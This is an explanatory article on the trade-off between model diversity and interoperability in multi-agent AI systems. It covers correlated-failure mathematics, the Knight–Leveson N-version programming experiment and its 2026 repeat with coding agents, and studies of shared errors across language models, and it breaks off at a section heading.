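# Diversity and interoperability in multi-agent AI systems: correlated failure against the cost of translation

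## What are monoculture and interoperability, and why do they conflict?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Today it is usually a language model connected to software. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a payment, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model for the next step. A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents whose actions depend on one another. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some of these agents are beginning to deal with agents that other companies run.

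Whoever sets up a multi-agent system has to decide how alike the agents should be. Agents of one kind exchange messages easily and can all be tested the same way, but they share the same flaws. Agents of different kinds are less likely to fail together, but someone has to make sure they interpret messages the same way.

### The terms

An implementation is a particular system that does a specified job. Two programs that approve invoices are two implementations of that job, even if they share no code. Agents often have much more in common. A company can run a hundred copies of one agent, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a single flaw can then appear in every copy, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Different models can also be closely related if they belong to the same model family,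 which is a set of models that share a developer and a base model or line of training. A base model is the network produced by the first long training on text, before anyone adapts it to particular tasks.

Farmers call a field planted with a single crop a monoculture. In computing the word means a population in which most systems run the same software or model for a given function. The worry is correlated failure, in which agents go wrong on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. If agent A gets a share *p* of its inputs wrong and agent B gets a share *q* wrong, independent failures would coincide on a share *p* × *q* of inputs. With error rates of 2 per cent each, that is one input in 2,500, whereas two copies that always err together both fail on one in 50. When a single event or flaw makes several components fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause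 failure. For example, an outage at the company that hosts a model stops every agent that depends on the model.

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages and act correctly on them. It depends on protocols, which are agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. Most of the difficulty is in acting correctly, because two systems can exchange messages and still act on them incorrectly.

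### Delivering, parsing and meaning

The lowest level of interoperability is delivering a message. The sender needs an address, a connection and permission to use it, and ordinary internet protocols provide most of this.

The receiver then has to parse the message, which means splitting it into parts and telling the date from the price. It can misread a free-form paragraph, so engineers often use a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message has and the values they may take. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a schema, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking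 agent would have asked for the missing details.

Agents that can parse each other's messages must also agree on what they mean. A schema can require a date in a field called "deadline", but one company may use the field for the day the goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two sides use the same words, field names or units with different operational meanings. The remedy is semantic translation, which converts a message so that the receiver acts on what the sender intended. Failures of meaning are also the hardest to notice. A message that never arrives or doesn't fit the schema usually produces an error, but a date in a date field passes every automatic check, and each agent goes on to act on its own reading. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, also treats such gaps as something an attacker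 could exploit.

### Five agents and a credit note

In a hypothetical buying group, five companies each use an agent to approve invoices, mostly from the same suppliers. The agents send one another the invoices they have approved so that the group can split shared bills and catch any supplier who charges twice.

Suppose first that all five agents run the same model. A supplier sends each company a credit note, a document that lowers what the customer owes, for 2,000 dollars. The supplier prints the figure without a minus sign, and the model mistakes the document for an invoice. Each agent pays 2,000 dollars where it should have deducted 2,000, so each company is out by 4,000 and the group by 20,000. This happens without an attacker or any messages between the agents. Cross-checking does not help much, because an agent that asks its neighbour to check the document is likely to get the same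 answer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI monocultures, notes that a failure of the whole system in a monoculture looks like successful corroboration.

Using different models spreads errors out but does not reduce their number if the models are equally accurate. Suppose all five companies receive the same thousand credit notes, and each company's agent has an error rate of 2 per cent. Together they will make about 100 wrong approvals, whichever models they use. If the agents always err together, all five companies will wrongly approve the same 20 or so notes. If they err independently, about 92 notes will be wrongly approved by one company and about 4 by two. Real cases lie somewhere in between, because copies of one model do not always give the same answer (language models choose their words partly at random) and different models are seldom fully independent. Diversity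 is worth having if a loss that hits everybody at once is worse than the same loss in scattered pieces, or if somebody compares the answers and investigates disagreements. Otherwise, the group gains very little from using five models.

Now suppose the companies run different models and different accounting systems. One agent sends a record with the entry "amount due: 1,000". Its company stores amounts before tax, but the receiving company stores them with tax included, so the receiving agent treats 1,000 as the full sum. With a sales tax of 20 per cent, the bill is really 1,200, and the supplier gets 200 too little. In the opposite case, an agent that receives 1,200 with tax included and adds the tax again will pay 1,440, which is 240 too much. Both messages arrive and fit the schema. These errors can occur even if all five models are very good at reading invoices, because the accounting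 systems record amounts differently.

### From computer worms to AI agents

People recognized this conflict well before language models became a concern. In *Contagion on the Internet*, a letter published in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in March 2002, the microbiologists Trudy Wassenaar and Martin Blaser compared computer viruses and worms with biological ones. They wrote that "the electronic monoculture that improves communication also increases the risk for contagion." They were referring to Microsoft Windows, whose dominance made it easier for people to share files but also gave worms a huge population of susceptible machines. An infection usually could not spread through a machine with another operating system or e-mail program, much as most biological viruses cannot jump between distant species.

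Wassenaar and Blaser's letter also contains the less famous half of the argument, which is that effective barriers against viruses impede communication. A user who asks the sender to confirm every unexpected attachment is safer but communicates more slowly.

The letter is weak evidence because it relies on analogy and a handful of well-known worms, with no measurements. The software developer Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, dismissed the wider case against software monoculture as "rubbish". The letter also covers only one of the two ways in which sameness does harm. A worm needs a common weakness and a connection between machines to spread, and a monoculture tends to supply both. Misreading the credit note requires only the common weakness, so cutting every link between the five companies would stop a worm but wouldn't prevent the misreading.

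*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) raised this concern about language-model agents under a new name, "monoculture collapse". The paper, published in July by the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, lists it as one of six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. Agents with the same or similar models share strategies, biases and limitations, so they can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. The paper's example, also hypothetical, is a bank's fraud-detection system with five specialised agents tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

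The paper distinguishes monoculture collapse from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error. Monoculture collapse can happen without any communication between agents, because the fault is there from the moment someone specifies the system. The paper also calls monoculture the status quo, because making agents different takes resources and gives up the easier maintenance and greater predictability of a standard.

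Communication failures are one of the six. Reid and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that manages a power grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a second blackout. Both agents were part of the same emergency response, but they used the word differently despite their common ownership. A common base model might not have prevented this either, since the misunderstanding came from training the agents for different jobs.

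It is hard to say how often any of this happens in practice. The Gradient Institute describes monoculture collapse as largely theoretical in mid-2025 and says that evidence has since begun to catch up, though the evidence it cites comes from tests of models and not from agents at work in companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on the risks of AI in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Evidence on agents is hard to gather for particular reasons. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that public incident databases record harms only once they have become public, while companies find the subtler failures internally and have little wish to advertise them. They also consulted firms in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding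 tools in which one agent assigns work to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats practices for managing the risks of multi-agent systems as a subject of continuing research. The buying group with five agents is therefore still ahead of most practice, and researchers know about it mainly from studying its parts in older software, tests on models and simulations.

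### What exactly is the same?

"Monoculture" sounds like a single property, but agents can be the same in several respects, and a group can be diverse in one of them and uniform in another. In their 2025 report Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check base models, tuning data and prompts separately (a prompt is the written instruction that a model receives along with its task). Suppliers and protocols belong on the list too. For the five companies it looks like this:

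| What all five share | What can go wrong for all five at once | Help with exchanging messages |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every agent misreads the same credit note | Some: the same wording tends to get the same reading |
| Training data | Different models all lack examples of one country's credit notes | Slight and indirect |
| Prompt | An instruction to pay any document with a total on it misleads every model | Considerable, if the prompt defines the terms |
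| Supplier | An outage or a faulty update affects every company | Only if the supplier also provides common formats |
| Protocol | A schema with no way to mark a credit note forces every agent to file it as an invoice | Large: this is what a protocol is for |

Mixed cases are probably the most common. The five companies could buy their agents from five software firms that all rent the same model, so the group would have different suppliers but only one underlying model. Switching to five models from five laboratories would not guarantee diversity, because most language models share the same basic architecture, learned from overlapping collections of web text and went through similar tuning on human feedback. Systems with different models can therefore still form a monoculture, as the Gradient Institute puts it, and measurements of the errors of several hundred models support that.

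The table also suggests that monoculture and interoperability conflict less than the 2002 letter implied. Sharing a protocol and the definitions behind it helps most with messages, while sharing a model and its training makes five agents misread the same credit note. In principle, a group can share the protocol and definitions without sharing the model. Reid and colleagues recommend roughly this in 2026, when they list common message schemas and a mix of models as defences against errors that pass from agent to agent. Two companies using the same schema can still read "amount due" differently, so they have to agree on definitions as well, and a gap in the agreed schema becomes a new flaw that everyone shares, as in the last row of the table.

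A monoculture is also harder to detect across companies than inside one. A single firm chooses its own models and can look them up. Reid and colleagues observe that a buying group may develop a monoculture by accident, because its members are likely to draw on the same few commercial providers, and no member can see or influence what the others run unless their agreement requires disclosure. Each of the five members could choose its model carefully, for its own good reasons, and the group could still end up relying on one model with no record that it does.

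## How much does redundancy help when failures are correlated?

Several agents are usually put on one job so that they can check one another. Suppose three agents read every document a supplier sends, each decides whether it is an invoice or a credit note, and the company follows the majority. Each agent gets 5 per cent of documents wrong. If they err independently, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 and all three with probability 0.05³. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.725 per cent of documents, so the vote removes about six in seven of the errors a single agent would make.

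Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's failures come from a flaw that affects all three together. A vote cannot correct those failures, which occur on 1 per cent of documents. The other failures, 4 per cent for each agent, are still independent and make the majority wrong on a little under half a per cent more. The majority is therefore wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time, twice as often as with independent agents. Adding more agents would not help much. Five independent agents would get the vote wrong on 0.12 per cent of documents, but five agents with the common flaw would get it wrong on about 1.06 per cent, and no number of agents can bring the rate below 1 per cent.

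Engineers call this the beta-factor model. A share β of each component's failures comes from causes that affect the whole group, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect only that component. In the example, β is 0.2. The nuclear industry led the work on such models, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the industry's first guideline to 1975.

The beta-factor model needs only one number besides the failure rate. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, notes that it ignores cases where more than one component fails but not all do. It therefore suits an outage at the company that hosts a shared AI model, which would stop every agent, better than a confusing document, which two agents out of three might misread. The alpha-factor model covers such partial failures by giving a separate probability to each number of simultaneous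 failures, so it needs more data.

### Ten systems that count as three

Voting suits questions with a yes-or-no answer. If the agents estimate a quantity instead, such as next month's electricity bill, the company would average their answers, and correlation then limits how precise the average can be. Let the error of each estimate have variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

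σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the *n* agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The correlated group is therefore as precise as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent agents, a figure called its effective number. With *r* = 0.3, ten agents have an effective number of 10 / 3.7, or 2.7. A hundred have just under 3.3, and no number of agents can exceed 1/*r*, or 3.33. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses this kind of ceiling for information sources in general. Groups of language models seem to have a similar limit. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Turkmen and colleagues in which correlated errors make the gains from majority voting level off.

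The effective number measures the precision of an average, though, and can badly mislead anyone who uses it to predict the result of a majority vote. Say that agents A and B both misread handwritten notes, B and C both misread notes in foreign currencies, and A and C both misread faxes. Each kind makes up 2.5 per cent of the documents, so every agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, as before. The correlation between any two agents is 0.47, which gives the three an effective number of about 1.5 and suggests a small improvement over one agent. But two of the three agents misread every document of these kinds, so the vote fails on 7.5 per cent of documents. The company would do better with any one of the agents alone, which would fail on 5 per cent.

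### Why separately built systems fail together

Neither β nor *r* explains why failures would overlap when different people built the systems without talking to each other. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for nearly everybody. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give a clear account of it in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

Imagine all the programs that developers might write for a job, some more likely than others. For each input, let *d* be the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on it. The failure rate of a random program, averaged over inputs, is E[*d*]. Now pick two programs separately. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability *d*². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is E[*d*²], and from the definition of variance

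E[*d*²] = E[*d*]² + Var(*d*)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practically any real job, two separately built programs will therefore fail together more often than they would under independence, even if their developers never met and had nothing in common.

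The extra term can be much larger than the first. Suppose 10 per cent of documents are hard, with *d* = 0.5, and no program ever fails on the rest. The average failure rate is again 5 per cent. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25 per cent of documents, but they actually both fail on 10 per cent × 0.5², or 2.5 per cent. Once one program has failed, the document must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

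When two systems check each other and stop if they disagree, the figure that matters is how often both fail together. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 this way. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over, so the danger was that both would be wrong at once. A company that sends a document to a clerk whenever two agents disagree faces the same risk. With hard documents like these, the clerk would never see the 2.5 per cent that both agents misread.

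A majority vote does even worse on these documents. Each agent is right about a hard document half the time, so a majority of three, five or fifty-one agents is also right half the time. The vote is wrong on 5 per cent of all documents, the same as a single agent. If *d* were 0.6 on the hard documents, a majority vote would be wrong more often than a single agent.

| How the failures fall | One agent wrong | Vote of three wrong | Vote of five wrong |
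|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 0.725% | 0.12% |
| A fifth of them strike all agents together | 5% | 1.5% | 1.06% |
| All on a hard tenth of documents, where *d* = 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Testing one agent can't show which of these three cases applies, because its error rate is the same in each. The Eckhardt-Lee model doesn't help much in predicting this either, because estimating *d* for a single input requires running many separately built programs on it. As Littlewood and colleagues observe, a new project won't have those programs.

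Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If *d*A and *d*B are the chances that a random program from method A or method B fails on an input, the two fail together with probability

E[*d*A] × E[*d*B] + Cov(*d*A, *d*B)

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, so programs from different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one tenth of the documents are hard for method A and a different tenth are hard for method B. Each method's programs have a 0.5 chance of failing on each of its hard documents and never fail on the rest. One program from each method would then never fail together, whereas independent failures would coincide on 0.25 per cent of documents.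 If half of the hard documents are the same for both methods, joint failure rises to 1.25 per cent, which is half the rate for two programs from one method but five times the rate under independence.

The second case is probably more realistic. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the best-known experiment on separately written programs, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Also, if programs from method B fail much more often than programs from method A, a pair with one of each may fail together more often than two from A. The theory's favourable results apply to systems that work as long as at least one program does. Mixing methods can do harm in a two-out-of-three vote,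 much as in the example of the handwritten notes, foreign notes and faxes.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a guard against software faults. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. The case for this method rested on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption statistically.

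Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia write nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, write 18, all in Pascal and all for the same task, which came from an aerospace company. Each program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project among themselves. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the acceptance test would not weed out a fault that many programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong.

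Each program was reliable on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1 per cent. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. Two programs failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and eight on two.

Even if the programs failed independently, some coincident failures would happen by chance. Knight and Leveson multiplied the 27 success rates to get the probability that no program fails on an input, then calculated the probability that exactly one fails. The remainder is the probability that two or more fail. With the published failure counts, their formula predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same figure. The actual number was ten times as high. Knight and Leveson reported a *z* value of 100.51, which puts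 the result about a hundred standard deviations above the prediction. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

One of the shared faults shows how this can happen without copying. The specification required programs to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A student can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case, in which the chosen point lies between the others. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the programs otherwise used different methods, but every input that made the second fail also made the first fail. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a gap in the students' understanding of geometry and ruled out the specification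 as the cause. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. Based on the published counts of joint failures, a vote of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, roughly a nineteenth as many. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold. These figures are averages, however, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, six of which were flawless.

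### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quoting the objections one by one.

The critics' main complaint was that the students had not practised N-version programming properly. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the 200 tests were meant only to ensure the programs were fit for the experiment. They added that the students' programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier experiment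 by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly may have picked difficult test cases.

Knight and Leveson found that programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code, as one would expect if the input itself is hard. Counting identical faults misses these shared failures. Knight and Leveson's critics reported different results from a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages and only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults found before acceptance. That count doesn't show how often the programs failed together, and the study had not published the failure data needed to test for independence.

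Another objection was that the missile problem, with its six-page specification, was too small to allow for diverse programs. The flight-control specification was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that it was so long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the flight-control programs more alike.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, mainly because other people repeated the result. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also had to reject independence. Those programs failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs when run singly and on 0.02 per cent when three voted, so the gain from voting was large there too. Neither side had evidence on whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures because, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged,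 nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods on the same problem. They concluded only that independence did not hold for this one application and that engineers should not rely on calculations that assume it.

Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse programs. They considered this weak evidence for diversity, since well-made single programs might have done equally well.

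### The same experiment with coding agents

For decades, the cost of writing the same program several times limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical industries. Language models have removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and they ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

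| Result over a million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

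The agents' programs also failed together more often than independence would predict, by a factor of 3.7, with a *z* value of 29.20. For the students' programs in 1986, the factor was ten and the *z* value was 100.51. Despite these lower figures, the agents' programs were much less independent for the purpose of voting. They failed about half as often as the students' programs individually, but more than three times as often in votes of three.

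The *z* value depends on how many inputs cause several programs to fail, but not on how many programs fail on each input. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input. In 2026, nearly all the joint failures came from a block of 419 inputs, and the published averages imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on them. Among the programs that failed at all, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs combined different agents or programming languages.

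Most of this comes from one error in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The difference is large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Three points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The faulty programs would report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

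The evidence for the usefulness of N-version programming with coding agents is thinner than Ron and colleagues suggest when they call their results the strongest evidence to date. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program is 173, not far above the figure for the vote. Voting mainly protected against an unlucky choice of program. That has some value, since a buyer cannot always tell beforehand which program is the bad one, and 68 per cent of the three-program systems never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. But none of the accepted programs that Codex wrote failed, so a buyer who chose Codex would have gained nothing from a vote.

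The experiment also covers only one small problem, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. The problem has been in print for forty years, so it may well have been in the models' training data.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming contest problems, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. A single program was right on every test for a problem 88 per cent of the time, a vote of three 90 per cent and a vote of five 91 per cent.

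For comparison, the researchers calculated how much each group would have gained if its members had failed independently. Votes of three achieved 43 per cent of that gain and votes of five 44 per cent. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Mixing programming languages made less difference than mixing models, and varying the prompt made hardly any, so asking one model to think unconventionally is a poor substitute for asking another model. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pairing closest to independence, achieved 69 per cent of the gain expected from independent failures with votes of five.

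But a pairing that gains more from voting can still be less reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS alone was right on 98 per cent of the problems for which its programs survived the basic tests, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97 per cent. This is the manager's problem from Littlewood and Miller's theory, in which a second method is different enough to help but not good enough to be worth including. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before considering a vote. Most of the models they used are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they did not test the largest ones, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

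Part of the missing 56 per cent comes from variation in difficulty rather than similarity between the models. The calculation of the independent gain treats every test of a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even programs with nothing in common gain less than this calculation predicts whenever difficulty varies, and it clearly varied here. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the programs' failures overlapped even more than on ordinary inputs. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce the problem, but did not claim to have removed it. The difference between 24 per cent for one model and 44 per cent for several is better evidence of how much sharing a model reduces the gain, because both figures come from the same problems and use the same standard of independence.

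## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

For most uses of AI models other than writing code, the evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice exams. Some organisations that rank models on these exams release the models' individual answers, so researchers can compare the mistakes of hundreds of models without running any of them.

### Ways to count agreement

Suppose two models sort ten documents into invoices (I), credit notes (C), reminders (R) and account statements (S).

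| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | I | I | I | R | S | C | S | C | C | R |
| Model A | I | I | I | R | S | C | R | I | I | S |
| Model B | I | I | I | R | S | R | S | I | I | I |

Raw agreement is the share of documents on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Accurate models can have high raw agreement simply because they are both usually right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on at least 81 per cent of documents even if their errors were independent.

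The rate of agreement when both models are wrong is calculated only from the documents they both miss. Both models miss documents 8, 9 and 10, and they give the same wrong answer to 8 and 9, so the rate is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Models that chose at random among the three possible wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The rate doesn't reflect how often the models fail together, so a pair that shared only one mistake in a million documents could still score 1.

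Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which measures agreement beyond what the models' accuracy predicts. Each model in the table is right 60 per cent of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of documents. Both would be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a third of those answers would match by chance, which adds 0.053. The expected agreement is therefore 0.413. CAPA divides the excess over this figure by the largest excess possible:

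(0.7 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.49

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. If a model's probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses them instead of the final answers, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as completely disagreeing.

Many researchers instead mark each answer as right or wrong and calculate the correlation between the two models' errors, which is the *r* in the formula for the effective number. For the table, the correlation is 0.58. It would be the same if the models had given different wrong answers to documents 8 and 9, although that would matter a great deal in a vote. A and B give the same wrong answer to document 8, so they would outvote a third model that recognised it as a credit note. They disagree on document 10,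 so they couldn't outvote a third model that got it right.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard.

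| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 15 per cent each, two unrelated models that both miss it would choose the same option with probability 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or just over half the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because it was attractive. The leaderboard figures therefore don't prove that models have inherited a common flaw, but a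 tempting wrong option can win a vote either way.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared their ratings with people's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual one makes every model appear to err in the same direction. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

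More accurate models shared more of their errors in all three datasets. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They also found that CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which they took as a sign that difficulty was not driving the trend.

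### Ten copies, or ten different models

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, play money to bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies correlated at 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

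Begin and colleagues then compared four small models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. According to the formula, ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, though the experiment did not include ten different models.

Although the paper's title suggests forecasting, the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Begin and colleagues accept that this may inflate the correlation. They also attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. In one family of models with 70 billion parameters, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.47 before this training to 0.75 after it. But accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent,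 and the comparison is between copies of one model. Training that makes a model answer more consistently will make its copies more alike, whether or not it makes the model more like its competitors.

Copies of a model can be technically independent and still share nearly all their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities few people know.

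In a 2026 paper, the errors of repeated estimates from one model correlated at 0.91 across questions. Almost no correlation remained after the model's average error on each question was subtracted. The estimates varied independently around the same wrong value, so averaging them removes the variation but not the shared error. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

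In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each model's error on a question was its predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27 per cent of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was 0.78.

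Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range he takes from earlier research. The comparison is shaky because his measure easily produces high correlations. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had read the questions, because both would be off by the same amount each time. Averaging their forecasts would gain nothing, so the 0.77 figure is a fair reason to doubt that asking three models would improve a forecast. It is much weaker evidence that the models reason alike. The models tested are also old now.

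### Similar wording and shared failure

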